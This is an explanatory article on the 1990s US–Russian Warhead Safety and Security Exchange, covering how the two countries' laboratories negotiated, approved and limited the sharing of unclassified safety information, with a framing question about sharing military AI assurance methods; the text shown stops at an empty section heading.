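# The US–Russian warhead safety and security exchanges of the 1990s, and what they imply for sharing military AI assurance methods

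## What were the exchanges, and why did they begin?

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) was an agreement between the United States and Russia that let their nuclear weapons laboratories share technical information on preventing warhead accidents and theft. The two governments signed it in Moscow on 16 December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union broke up, and let it expire in 2005. The name also covers the workshops, studies and contracts that the laboratories ran under the agreement. WSSX grew out of less formal contacts between the same laboratories in 1992 and 1993. Writers on AI governance now cite it when they ask whether military rivals could share methods for keeping AI systems safe.

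Much of what outsiders know about how the exchanges began comes from participants' recollections. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, Siegfried Hecker gathered the recollections of 22 American and Russian participants between 2012 and 2015. Most were recalling work they were proud of from some twenty years earlier, and their accounts sometimes disagree on dates and numbers. Memoranda from the time are more reliable where they survive.

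### Safety, security and secrecy

Warhead safety means preventing the accidental nuclear detonation of a warhead or the accidental scattering of its nuclear material. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* allows American weapons at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident such as a truck crash and fire. Engineers achieve this partly with components called weaklinks. A warhead cannot work without its weaklinks, and they fail under fairly mild heat or shock, so a fire disables the weapon before breaking down the barriers around the firing circuits.

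Warhead security means preventing theft, seizure or unauthorized use. Security measures include guards, fences and a rule that nobody may work on a warhead alone. Another is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon itself, so a thief who got past the guards would still need the code to arm it. American weapons engineers use "surety" to mean safety and security together, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Summary Report* (2019) on a workshop about US warheads. Russian has a single word for safety and security, and Paul White (1994) noted in *Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientific Interactions with the Former Soviet Union* that the term "physical protection" was used to avoid confusion when only security was meant.

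Reliability is the probability that a warhead works when its owner intends it to, for instance that a bomb still detonates on command after twenty years in storage. Performance is the effect it then has, such as whether the explosion reaches its planned size. The Department of Defense distinguishes safety, which concerns how things fail, from reliability, which concerns what has to work. This distinction mattered a great deal to diplomats because American advice on safety made a Russian warhead less likely to go off in a Russian rail yard, while advice on reliability would have made it a more dependable weapon against the United States. US policy kept reliability and performance out of the exchanges.

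Secrecy was the other limit on the exchanges. When a government classifies information, it formally declares it a state secret that only people with the right clearance may see. Both countries classify the internal design of their warheads, but not the general mathematics of estimating how often a train derails, which is useful to anyone who ships warheads by rail. The WSSX agreement itself, *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), allowed the US and Russian governments to exchange only unclassified information, though either side could mark some of it as sensitive and keep it from third parties.

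### The laboratories and their ministries

Each country had two laboratories that designed nuclear explosives and one that specialized in the engineering around them. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), American scientists describe VNIIEF as the counterpart of Los Alamos and VNIITF as that of Livermore. Alexei Sokovishin of VNIIA told Hecker that cooperation was easier because VNIIA resembled Sandia.

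| American laboratory | Russian counterpart | Main weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | VNIIEF (Institute of Experimental Physics), Sarov | Nuclear explosives |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | VNIITF (Institute of Technical Physics), Snezhinsk | Nuclear explosives |
| Sandia, New Mexico | VNIIA (Institute of Automation), Moscow | Non-nuclear parts, including safety and control devices |

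Sarov and Snezhinsk were closed cities. Soviet mapmakers left them off maps, and officials called them by the code names Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70.

The American laboratories belonged to the Department of Energy. The Russian institutes answered to the Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom, which President Boris Yeltsin formed early in 1992 and put under Viktor Mikhailov. Mikhailov was a weapons scientist who already knew some of the Americans from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured a nuclear test at the other's test site. The two defense ministries, which held the deployed warheads, also took part.

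### The danger after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed in May 1992 to destroy the weapons on their soil or return them to Russia, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline*. Arms control meant moving still more warheads. Senator Sam Nunn told a U.S. Senate hearing that the two START agreements would take tens of thousands of American and former Soviet strategic warheads out of deployment without requiring either side to eliminate any. All of these weapons had to be moved, guarded and stored, and those the governments chose to scrap had to be dismantled.

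Hecker and White judged the risk of an accident differently. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that disassembly is the most dangerous part of a weapon's life and that he had been almost certain there would be an accident. White, writing in August 1994, called warhead accidents extremely unlikely and argued only that the wave of dismantlement would temporarily expose more warheads to them. White was addressing a public conference in the middle of the work and had reason not to alarm anyone, while Hecker was speaking long after the danger had passed. Both reasoned that more handling brings more chances for something to go wrong, and neither gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

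Jay Kosminsky (1992), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, warned that thousands of scientists and technicians in the Soviet weapons complex faced drastic funding cuts and, in many cases, unemployment. American officials also feared that some would sell their knowledge abroad, or that nuclear material would leave with them. By Hecker's figures, Russia held close to 150,000 kilograms of plutonium, and a bomb takes about six. On the Russian side, Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF recalled the threat of a terrorist who already worked inside, which had been unthinkable in Soviet times.

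### Equipment, science and warheads

Two other programs ran alongside WSSX and are easily confused with it. The larger one, usually known by the names of Senators Nunn and Richard Lugar, supplied equipment. President George H. W. Bush signed the Nunn-Lugar law on 12 December 1991, authorizing $400 million to transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), which participants called the umbrella agreement, set the general terms on 17 June 1992; SSD stood for "safe, secure dismantlement". The Pentagon ran the program. Most of the money had to go to American suppliers, so Russia mainly received hardware and training. White's list includes flexible armored blankets to shield warheads from small-arms fire, kits to make warhead railcars safer, containers for parts from dismantled weapons, and mobile x-ray machines for looking inside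 damaged weapons. The United States gave help and Russia received it, and the umbrella agreement gave American officials the right to examine how the Russians used it.

Lab-to-lab programs were joint projects that American and Russian laboratories arranged directly, with their governments' permission but often without a treaty. They began in earnest in February 1992, when the directors of VNIIEF and VNIITF visited Los Alamos and Livermore and the American directors returned the visit two weeks later. Hecker took a list of possible projects to Washington, where officials told him they would not approve all of them. In March the Departments of Energy and State issued guidelines for such work. According to *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories*, the guidelines steered the work toward subjects outside weapons, and the aim was to keep weapons scientists busy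 enough that they would not emigrate. In a typical project, scientists from Los Alamos and VNIIEF ran a joint physics experiment at Sarov on 22 September 1993, using a Russian explosive-driven generator and American instruments.

WSSX covered the warheads themselves, which lab-to-lab science avoided. Under it, the two sides exchanged technical knowledge, and each government paid its own costs unless they agreed otherwise in writing.

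In practice, the boundaries between the programs were blurred. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF admitted to Hecker that the laboratories had disguised some lab-to-lab work as Nunn-Lugar work because lab-to-lab had no budget at the time. Yuri Barmakov, the director of VNIIA, said that his institute never sorted its projects by agreement and thought of them all as business with the American laboratories. Any count of "WSSX projects" from the early years is therefore rough.

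### The request of December 1992

The first conversations were about equipment. Mikhailov led a delegation to Washington at the end of November 1991, while Congress was still working on the Nunn-Lugar bill, and was most interested in emergency response gear and plutonium containers. In May 1992 Sandia's engineers showed Russian officers and Minatom officials a Kevlar blanket that had stopped a bullet. *Nuclear Weapons*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, includes a photograph of the demonstration. That summer American engineers met Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF in Omaha, Nebraska, to discuss a container that could carry and store warhead cores and survive an accident.

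Ilkaev returned in December 1992 with a delegation under Georgi Tsyrkov, a senior Minatom official. At Sandia they reviewed the container's first impact and fire tests. At Los Alamos they discussed a storage building for nuclear material from dismantled warheads. On the sidelines, the Russians asked for a separate talk with American specialists about dismantlement. They said the work was going to plan, but certain problems might slow it and some cooperation might help. Ilkaev named several topics and cautioned that both sides would have to handle such sensitive matters carefully.

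White, who was there representing Los Alamos, thought the opening was unprecedented. A laboratory could not accept it alone, so he promised to involve the governments. He reported the request to Washington but got no answer.

None of the participants fully explains the silence. David Nokes, who later led the joint work for Sandia, blamed a slow process that required several agencies to agree, and officials who still regarded Russia as the enemy. The change of president probably contributed too. Bill Clinton replaced Bush on 20 January 1993 and ordered a broad review of national security policy. Steve Andreasen, who worked on these issues at the National Security Council, remembered the administration settling its nuclear policies one by one over the following months.

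### The Surety Technology Initiative

In early 1993 Sandia started what it called the Surety Technology Initiative. This was a change of heart, since its director had declined a late invitation to join the American directors' 1992 trip to Russia, judging it too politically risky. Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, paid for the initiative from internal funds, put Nokes in charge and brought in Los Alamos and Livermore.

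Nokes took the idea to the Department of Energy in April. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia*, specialists from all six laboratories would hold workshops on the methods and engineering of safety and security, but would not discuss anything specific to weapons. For example, they could discuss how to estimate the risk of a transport accident without mentioning the truck's cargo. A few officials were willing to support the idea, and Nokes recalled that "no one in Washington was willing to say no to this activity." Energy officials endorsed a first approach to the Russians, and the State Department approved joint seminars.

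Six Americans and about 30 Russians met in Ekaterinburg on 6–8 July 1993, at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences outside the closed cities. Evgeny Avrorin, VNIITF's scientific leader, headed the Russian group. White remembered someone shouting "Colleagues!" as the Americans reached the top of the stairs. The two sides agreed to hold workshops on risk assessment and transport security, discussed the safe handling of explosives, and thought they should draw up a glossary. The Americans then went to Moscow, where Mikhailov was the official host and specialists from VNIIEF joined the plan. The memoranda from the two meetings also list as topics hazardous materials, human reliability and the translation of technical documents.

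VNIITF hosted the first symposium in Snezhinsk from 29 September to 4 October 1993. More than 170 specialists attended, focusing on risk assessment and on what happens to equipment in abnormal conditions such as fires and crashes. A few weeks later, nearly 60 Americans and 25 Russians met for a week in Albuquerque to discuss transport and accident-resistant containers. VNIIEF hosted the next meeting in Sarov in January and February 1994, with 60 papers on hazardous materials. None of the 23 American participants had been to the city before. Livermore hosted the last meeting, on the safety of high explosives, that spring.

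By the end of September 1993, when the first symposium had barely begun, Nokes counted 40 projects with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all, or an average of $12,500 each. These sums were trivial for an American weapons laboratory. Hagengruber later set up an account of $1 million, most of which he said Sandia spent in Russia.

The symposia contributed to the later agreement mainly by showing that Russian scientists could talk to Americans without breaking any rules. Voznyuk argued that WSSX came about because Russian security officers saw this for themselves, and White thought the symposia had the same effect on the governments. Both men had helped run the program, so they had an interest in saying so, but the order of events fits their account. Two symposia took place before the governments began formal negotiations, and a third took place at about the time of the first round.

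### From draft to agreement

Everyone involved regarded the symposia as a stopgap while the governments worked on something more formal. In August 1993 American representatives, now with talking points from their government, discussed the framework of an agreement with the Russians for the first time. White recalled that Ilkaev had prepared by going over the issues with officials in Moscow. The Clinton administration then authorized preliminary talks for October, right after the Snezhinsk symposium. At those talks the Russians presented a draft. Lev Ryabev, a deputy to Mikhailov, said that Minatom had worked out the details under the general direction of the Foreign Ministry.

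Formal negotiations opened in February 1994. Two more short rounds followed in the spring and early summer, and the negotiators then initialed a final text. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Mikhailov signed it on 16 December 1994. The agreement entered into force on 1 June 1995, after each government had completed its legal procedures and notified the other.

VNIIA sent Sandia 54 project proposals in October 1994, and the two laboratories signed their first eight contracts in February 1995. That same month, experts met to list topics for exchange under WSSX. Work on the safety of dismantling warheads, which the Russians had raised in December 1992, moved much more slowly. The two sides did not hold a formal workshop on it until June 2000.

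### What each side wanted

The 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl was a large part of why the Russian engineers wanted the exchanges. Ilkaev said it had convinced most of Russia's weapons specialists that rules and discipline were not enough, and that they needed technical devices to reduce the influence of human error. The Americans were ahead in such devices, and the Russians wanted to learn about them. For Arkady Brish, a veteran designer at VNIIA, Chernobyl showed why an accident with a nuclear weapon could never be allowed to happen. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from CISAC, Stanford University's center for international security, also connects the Russian interest with a wish to reassure citizens and foreigners who remembered the disaster.

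The participants disagree about how much money mattered. Barmakov said that VNIIA was motivated at the start by both curiosity and material interest, and that even modest contracts were a great help. Voznyuk acknowledged the hardship but denied that it was the main motive, and stressed the wish to talk to American colleagues face to face. Barmakov's account is hard to dismiss because he said his institute was better off than most of Minatom's, and if it needed the contracts, poorer institutes presumably needed them more. But money does not explain the choice of subject, since the institutes could earn it from pure physics with less trouble from their security services, yet the Russians still asked to talk about dismantlement.

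American officials mostly wanted to prevent accidents, thefts of nuclear material, and the departure of weapons scientists for other countries. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration* contrasts this with the scientists' own motive, the pleasure of doing new work together. Surety also had a practical appeal for the laboratories. Nokes said Americans broadly agreed on it because it gave them something meaningful to discuss with the Russians without raising classification problems. Hagengruber wanted a lasting friendly relationship and regarded the money as an investment in peace.

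Ryabev insisted that both sides had to gain, because a one-sided arrangement would create suspicion. Even so, Vladimir Rogachev of VNIIEF recalled that some Russian agencies balked at the agreement, and Hecker recalled that the Russian government worried about the Americans learning too much. Charles Curtis, a former senior Department of Energy official, wrote in a foreword to Hecker's history of the laboratory contacts that many people on either side could have stopped the cooperation at any time by deciding that the risk or the cost was too high.

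## Who decided what could cross, and by what rules?

American and Russian engineers needed approval from a joint committee and from their own governments before they could discuss a topic. The 1994 agreement created the committee, which brought together the US Department of Energy, its Russian counterpart Minatom and the two defense ministries. In Washington, several agencies reviewed each topic. In Moscow, Minatom and its institutes worked out most of the details under general guidance from above. Some of the rules were in the agreement, some were in American policy papers of 1995 and 1996, and some were unwritten habits.

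### The subjects in Article 3

WSSX is a short agreement of eight articles and an annex on intellectual property. In Article 3 the U.S. and Russian governments listed the subjects on which their specialists could exchange information:

- technology for keeping warheads and their materials safe and secure during dismantlement
- technology for improving the safety, security and physical protection of warheads and their parts "through external means"
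- technical assessment of openly available material about warhead design, and criteria for deciding what to publish

The governments could change the list by agreement, and they widened it when they renewed WSSX in 2000.

The words "through external means" mattered because there are two ways to protect a warhead. Engineers can change the warhead itself, for instance by giving it an explosive that is harder to set off. This requires knowing the design, and a new explosive may change how well the weapon works. Engineers can also change what surrounds the warhead, such as the shipping container, the railcar or the alarm on the storage vault. This requires only a few facts about the warhead, such as its weight, its dimensions and the temperature it can stand. American engineers could therefore help protect Russian warheads without learning how they worked or making them more powerful.

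Even a few facts about the load can be revealing, though. Jerry Freedman, who worked on Sandia's plutonium container before the agreement existed, told Hecker that the size of Russian pits and the heat they gave off were delicate issues. A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead, so its size is part of the design. German Smirnov of VNIIA, who later co-chaired the working group on storage and transport, still thought his group had the least sensitive issues, which he said made progress easier.

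The agreement served dismantlement least well, although that was the subject of the Russians' original request. Dismantling a warhead requires working inside it, and the order in which the parts come off depends on the warhead's design. Article 3 did not restrict dismantlement work to external means, but the ban on classified information still applied. White suspected that the laboratories held only one workshop on dismantlement because the subject was sensitive.

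The clause on published material addressed a different danger, that a memoir or physics paper would threaten both countries by revealing too much about warheads. Both governments had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and they reaffirmed the promise in the preamble to WSSX. Yuri Barmakov of VNIIA recalled being pleasantly surprised that the Americans cared as much as the Russians did about stopping the spread of weapons information. But the subject was awkward for two rivals to discuss, because an expert who calls a published drawing dangerous also suggests that it is accurate.

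### A veto for each ministry

Under Article 5, a Steering Committee ran the program, with members from the Department of Energy, the US Department of Defense, Minatom and the Russian Ministry of Defense. A Coordinating Group drafted the list of exchanges and sent it to the committee for approval. It could also set up working groups on the Article 3 subjects and define how each would pass information, subject to the committee's confirmation. According to White, an American and a Russian from matching laboratories co-led each working group. Los Alamos and VNIIEF led the work on dismantlement, Sandia and VNIIA on external protection, and Livermore and VNIITF on emergency response and the handling of sensitive information.

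The Steering Committee and the Coordinating Group both decided by consensus, so any member could block a proposal. A Russian general who thought a workshop came too close to deployed weapons could stop it even if Minatom was in favor, and a Pentagon official could likewise block a proposal that the Department of Energy supported. The agreement named the six laboratories as "principal participants" but gave them no seats of their own on the committee. The people at the laboratories, who most wanted the exchanges, could therefore propose topics but not approve them.

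The agreement allowed the two sides to exchange documents, hold meetings and carry out coordinated studies, projects and experiments. For the studies, projects and experiments, Article 7 required a separate document with detailed guidelines, which the Department of Energy and Minatom both had to approve. The parties to a contract also had to agree on who would own any invention they expected from it, or leave that invention out of the contract.

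Under Article 7, if a Russian plant used American safety information and still had an accident, Russia could not sue the Americans who had supplied it, and the same applied in reverse. This removed one reason for engineers to withhold safety advice that would be used in dangerous places.

### A level between public and secret

Article 6 allowed the two countries to share only unclassified information. The negotiators did not specify whose classification rules applied, but each government had to follow its own laws and chose what to classify. An item could therefore be secret in one country and unclassified in the other. Engineers from the stricter country could then listen but could hardly reply, so in practice a topic was of little use for an exchange unless both sides treated it as unclassified.

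Suppose that a Sandia engineer had written a paper on how the alarms in a storage vault behave in extreme cold. If American officials classified the paper, the Russians could not see it. If they released it as an ordinary technical report, a thief could read it too. Article 6 gave them another choice. They could leave the paper unclassified, mark it as sensitive and send it to VNIIA under these conditions:

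- VNIIA had to treat the paper as sensitive, even if Russian rules would not have required it.
- Only as many people could read it as the exchange required.
- Nobody could pass it to a third party without clear American consent.
- The Russians could use it only for the purposes of the agreement, which were the safety and security of warheads and their materials.

The sender decided what to mark, according to its own laws, and the receiver protected the information under the receiver's laws. The restriction on use covered everything that crossed, marked or not. In Article 8, both sides agreed to keep protecting sensitive information if the agreement ended.

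Neither side could check that the other was obeying these rules. American officials, for example, could not find out who in Sarov had read a report. The agreement had no inspections or penalties, and the two governments had to settle disputes by talking to each other. The restriction on use was weaker still, because a designer who has learned how an explosive behaves in a fire cannot set that knowledge aside when returning to other work. The two governments could trust each other with the middle level because the ban on classified information kept out the most dangerous material and so limited the possible damage. If a sensitive paper leaked, the sender would have lost something of value but not a state secret.

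The agreement left the practical arrangements to the Steering Committee, which had to write guidelines for passing information between the two sides. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF counted these procedures among the program's achievements.

### How Washington approved topics

American law set the outer limit. The Atomic Energy Act's provisions on nuclear cooperation with other countries let the president authorize the sharing of some secret nuclear information for peaceful uses, but none on the design or fabrication of atomic weapons. Within that limit, officials at first decided case by case what the laboratories could share. In August 1993, for example, the American team carried written talking points that set out what its members could tell the Russians.

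By 1995 the White House wanted more systematic rules, mainly because of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which was then under negotiation. The treaty would forbid all nuclear test explosions, including very small ones, so governments would have to judge aging warheads by inspection, calculation and laboratory experiment. In August 1995 President Clinton wrote to President Yeltsin to propose a complete ban and said the United States was interested in more contact between the laboratories. That October the two presidents met at Hyde Park, New York, and agreed that their experts should discuss scientific cooperation under a test ban.

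Ten days or so before the summit, on 13 October, Robert Bell of the National Security Council sent draft "Ground Rules" for such cooperation to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They are in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026), a file of declassified White House papers. Bell's office wrote them for the test-ban talks and not for WSSX, but they state the American criteria more plainly than the agreement does:

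- All discussions would be unclassified, consistent with the Atomic Energy Act and subject to American classification procedures.
- The work would focus on the safety and security of the stockpile and on fundamental physics.
- Activities with "direct applications" to weapon design, or to better military performance, were off limits.
- The two sides could start talking at once, but they would not begin to cooperate until the test ban treaty had been signed.

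Going beyond the limits on secrecy or weapons work would require a new decision by the US government. The ground rules also required a joint task force from the Department of Energy and the office of the Secretary of Defense to compare each proposal with the criteria and report to a wider group of agencies within 30 days. Satisfying both departments was a fairly serious test, because the Department of Energy ran the laboratories that wanted the work, while the Defense Department had to plan for a possible war with the country that would receive the results.

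Bell asked Steve Andreasen, a colleague at the National Security Council, to draft a presidential directive that would make the ground rules permanent. Clinton signed it as Presidential Decision Directive 47 in March 1996. The exact day is uncertain because a catalogue entry for the Clinton Presidential Library's *PDD-47* (1996) gives 4 March, while the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* gives 21 March. The directive stayed secret for years, until the Clinton Presidential Library released records on it after a declassification request.

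Andreasen quoted two of the directive's aims to Hecker. One was to contribute to openness and to the safe and secure upkeep and reduction of the Russian stockpile. The other was to sustain the "scientific competence of individuals responsible for ensuring confidence" in both countries' stockpiles. The October ground rules repeat the phrase about competence, so the drafters evidently kept at least some of the earlier text, and probably the prohibitions too. In February 1998 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, described the rules then in force in its report *Nuclear Weapons: U.S. Cooperation With Other Countries*. Agencies had to approve every topic through a joint review, and only unclassified information could be shared.

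WSSX had already been in force since June 1995 when Clinton signed the directive. The directive made the laboratories' work part of a broader policy and expanded the range of subjects that work covered. Andreasen traced the directive to the review of national security policy that Clinton ordered on taking office, and rejected the idea that the test ban was the only motive. Andreasen also credited a Moscow summit of April 1996, but Clinton had signed the directive before then.

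### The Reis–Ryabev protocol

The two governments turned this policy into a joint program in three meetings. Victor Reis, the head of defense programs at the Department of Energy, met Lev Ryabev of Minatom in London in December 1995, and their delegations recommended areas for cooperation. Specialists identified topics in May 1996. On 24 June 1996 Reis and Ryabev signed a protocol in Moscow that covered three areas:

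| Area | Relation to WSSX |
|---|---|
| Computations, experiments and materials | Outside WSSX |
| Nuclear weapons safety and security | Included WSSX |
| Monitoring and verifying the test ban | Outside WSSX |

*Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* (2023), a set of slides whose latest entry is from August 2002, summarizes the protocol's conditions. The two sides would work in fundamental areas of science, keep to unclassified topics, avoid direct applications to warheads and choose exchanges that benefited both countries. The slides don't make clear whether these conditions governed all three areas or only the one on computations, experiments and materials, where they were most needed.

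Freedman, who was by then working in Washington, recalled that Russian proposals multiplied between the London and Moscow meetings. Freedman said the difficulty was describing and packaging the topics so that "wary officials" in both governments would approve them. Freedman and Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF worked on these problems so intensely that both chose not to attend the signing of the document they had prepared. The remark about packaging suggests that a proposal's chances depended on its wording as well as its content. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone misled the reviewers, since a narrower description could also commit the engineers to narrower work.

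Even after a topic was approved, the Departments of State and Commerce separately controlled the export of equipment for it. They refused to allow the export of the fast computers that the Russians had expected to receive for the joint work.

The timing of the meetings fits the American condition that cooperation should wait for the test ban. Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996. The General Accounting Office counted meetings of the safety and security group from November 1996, of the monitoring group from February 1997, and of the computations group in April 1997. But workshops under WSSX had begun in November 1995, so the condition evidently did not delay work that the 1994 agreement already covered.

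### How Moscow approved topics

Hecker asked Ryabev whether Russia had a document like Directive 47. Ryabev replied that it had nothing so detailed. Yeltsin's guidance was that Russia needed a test ban covering explosions of any size, with thorough monitoring. Ryabev and the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, discussed how to apply this guidance, and specialists at the nuclear institutes then wrote the detailed instructions. The Foreign Ministry coordinated the work through a group under Grigory Berdennikov.

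Some of the people who wrote the Russian rules came from the institutes that would take part in the exchanges. In the United States, the White House drafted the criteria and sent them to the agencies for comment. An advantage of the Russian method was that the people writing the rules knew which facts about a warhead were sensitive. But it also required a lot of trust in them, because they had a professional interest in seeing the work approved.

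Some Russian rules were little more than a minister's instruction. When the Americans invited Arkady Brish of VNIIA to lecture in the United States, Mikhailov agreed and told him to explain broad approaches without going into details, evidently trusting him to judge what counted as a detail.

Ryabev said that persuading the government to cooperate on warhead safety had not been a major problem, because Mikhailov and the institutes' scientists "knew where the boundaries lay." Ryabev also screened projects for the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and claimed he could tell at once which were possible. Ilkaev also remembered few obstacles and credited the two countries' leaders, who had approved the cooperation and, as far as possible, the specific projects.

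Others at the institutes remembered more resistance. Some Russian agencies had balked at the WSSX agreement itself, and Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF recalled that the authorities later turned down a proposal to model dismantlement on computers. Ryabev was one of the officials who gave approval, so the process would probably have looked smoother to him than to people at the institutes waiting for an answer. Their accounts may also differ because Ryabev was mostly describing how the cooperation began, while Voznyuk was explaining how it ended.

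### Where safety ended and performance began

The General Accounting Office wrote its 1998 letter because Floyd Spence, who chaired the House Committee on National Security, wanted to know whether other countries were using American programs to obtain information for their nuclear weapons. The letter covered Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. According to the letter, the Department of Energy divides the care of nuclear weapons into safety, security, reliability and performance, and calls the four together "stockpile stewardship". American policy was not to run joint stewardship programs with any of the five. The United States had projects with Russia, but they were unclassified and concerned only safety and security.

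The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, by contrast, describes Directive 47 as a framework for cooperation in stockpile stewardship, and Ryabev told Hecker that the two sides had worked together on stewardship and the science behind it. The accounts differ partly because they use "stewardship" in different senses. The auditors used it for a program that includes reliability and performance, while others used it for any work that helps look after old warheads. The accounts also differ because much of the science on the protocol's list is useful for both purposes.

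The following table takes four of the topics that the slides list under computations, experiments and materials, and gives an example of each use.

| Topic | Use in safety | Use in reliability or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Models of high explosives | Predicting whether an explosive will go off in a fire | Predicting how it will detonate on command |
| Aging of materials | Finding out whether old explosive has become easier to set off | Finding out whether an old warhead still works |
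| Strength and melting of materials under sudden loads | Predicting how a part will deform in a crash | Predicting how metal will behave when explosives compress it |
| Methods for very large parallel computers | Simulating an accident | Simulating a nuclear explosion |

Officials could not separate these uses by subject, so they relied on purpose and wording. The slides list models of high explosives "for safety assessments", and the General Accounting Office found that the safety and security group had discussed the "safety effects" of aging explosives. Both phrases limited the engineers to the safety side of the subject. The slides also limit some studies to "mutually agreed materials". The mathematics that describes a metal under great pressure is much the same for copper as for plutonium, but measurements on copper reveal far less about a bomb. By choosing the material, the two sides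 could work on the method without sharing their most sensitive numbers.

The ban on *direct* applications left room for indirect ones, and American officials knew it. A list of possible areas for cooperation in the October 1995 papers from the Clinton Presidential Library begins with fundamental physics "important to stockpile stewardship". Ryabev said the joint work gave Russia no practical solutions for its warheads, but it deepened the institutes' understanding of basic science and had a positive impact on the scientists who looked after the weapons.

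This was close to the purpose of Directive 47, which was to sustain the competence of the people who vouched for the stockpiles. Those people had to judge both whether the weapons were safe and whether they would work. At the London meeting, Freedman had asked Ryabev what the greatest worry was about maintaining Russian warheads under a test ban. "People," Ryabev answered. He explained that small changes would build up in the weapons over the years, and that scientists who had never designed or tested one would not recognize the risks. Joint research could help keep weapons scientists in practice, but doing so would also make them somewhat better at judging reliability.

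The American rules kept reliability and performance out of the joint work, but they could not prevent Russian scientists from applying the general skills they gained to the rest of the Russian weapons program. The US government accepted this because it also feared that if Russia lost confidence in its weapons, it might be less willing to give up nuclear tests, and that a stockpile in the hands of people who did not understand it would be dangerous to everyone.

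The auditors' finding that the projects stayed within safety and security is good evidence for the period up to the end of 1997. It is weaker evidence about the computations and materials work. That group had met only once by January 1998, while the safety and security group had met seven times, so the hardest cases had barely come up.

### Vorontsova's three fields

Vorontsova later divided information into three categories: what could not be exchanged under any conditions, what could pass only between American and Russian specialists, and what could be shared worldwide. WSSX, Vorontsova said, was largely confined to the second category.

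The agreement has the same structure, although it does not set it out as a scheme:

| Vorontsova's field | Corresponding rule in the agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never exchangeable | Only unclassified information may cross (Article 6) | The internal design of a warhead |
| Exchangeable between the two sides' specialists | The sender may mark information as sensitive, and the receiver must protect it (Article 6) | A paper on weaknesses in vault alarms |
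| Open to the world | Both sides may publish articles and reports from joint work (annex) | A general method for estimating the risk of a rail accident |

Vorontsova described the boundary around secret information as absolute, but the American papers of October 1995 treated it as current policy. They noted that if the two sides ever wanted classified discussions, they would need to conclude an agreement allowing them.

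The joint work itself also put pressure on the boundary of the middle field. Vorontsova recalled that as 2005 approached, the contracts became "smaller and deeper, meaning more sensitive". After several years, the engineers had covered many of the general questions, and the specific ones that remained were closer to the weapons. A detailed project could be unacceptable even if an introductory lecture on the same topic had been allowed.

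### Six screening questions

The decisions of the 1990s about which topics could be shared followed a pattern that six questions mostly describe. Some of the questions are based on the agreement or on written American policy, and others can only be inferred from what people did. Neither government wrote a full list of tests that a topic had to pass. The ground rules of 1995 came closest, but they were an American draft for a related program.

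| Screening question | Support in the texts | Support in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Is it unclassified on both sides? | Strong: Article 6 and the ground rules | Each government applied its own secrecy laws |
| Does it serve safety or security and not performance? | Strong for safety and security (Articles 1 and 3); the ban on performance comes from American policy | Engineers limited topics to the "safety effects" of a process |
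| Can engineers explain it from outside the design? | Partial: "external means" applies to one subject in Article 3 | Storage and transport were easier to discuss than dismantlement |
| Would it help someone defeat the sender's own safeguards? | None directly | Inferred from the limits on who could read sensitive papers |
| Do both sides gain? | Moderate: Article 1 refers to safety "in both States", and the protocol called for mutual benefit | Ryabev warned that one-sided gains would cause suspicion |
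| Can the two sides keep it from third parties? | Strong for sensitive information (Articles 6 and 8) | WSSX exchanges stayed largely between the two countries |

The question about defeating safeguards has the least support. None of the participants described it as a rule, and the October 1995 list included sensors and systems for physical security, so officials did not regard all security technology as too dangerous to share. But while safety measures guard against accidents such as fires, security measures guard against people, and a detailed account of how a lock works can help a thief open it. An official reviewing a paper on coded locks would have had to consider this risk even if no document required it.

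A proposal that offered one side nothing was unlikely to survive, partly because every ministry on the Steering Committee had a veto. But the gains did not have to be equal or of the same kind. Ilkaev said the Russians looked for areas that would be useful to them without touching on sensitive research. They could learn from American safety devices, while the Americans could regard a safer Russian stockpile as a gain in itself.

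A method for estimating the risk of a rail accident easily meets the criteria for sharing. It was unclassified in both countries, it had nothing to do with the power of a warhead, and engineers could explain it without mentioning what was on the train. Both countries moved warheads, so both could use it. It would have been little help to a thief and done little harm if a third country had learned it. The wiring of a particular coded lock fails several of these criteria, since it is part of a secret design and would help someone bypass the lock.

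Most proposals fell between these two, and whether they were approved depended on how much detail the engineers wanted to discuss. Engineers could give a talk on why explosives become more sensitive with age, but not one on the explosive in a particular warhead. They therefore had some control over the outcome, because they could often get a forbidden topic approved by presenting it more generally.

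## How could engineers discuss safety without revealing a design?

Even after their governments had approved a topic, engineers had to judge how much they could say about it. Answering a question about a shipping container could reveal the size of the part inside, and objecting to a measuring instrument could reveal what the critic feared it would detect. To avoid such disclosures, American and Russian specialists filtered measurements, worked from the outside of the weapon, discussed principles instead of particular designs, and reacted to each other's ideas without explaining their own. Later they worked on instruments that hid a secret measurement and displayed only a yes or a no.

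### Filtering the cables in 1988

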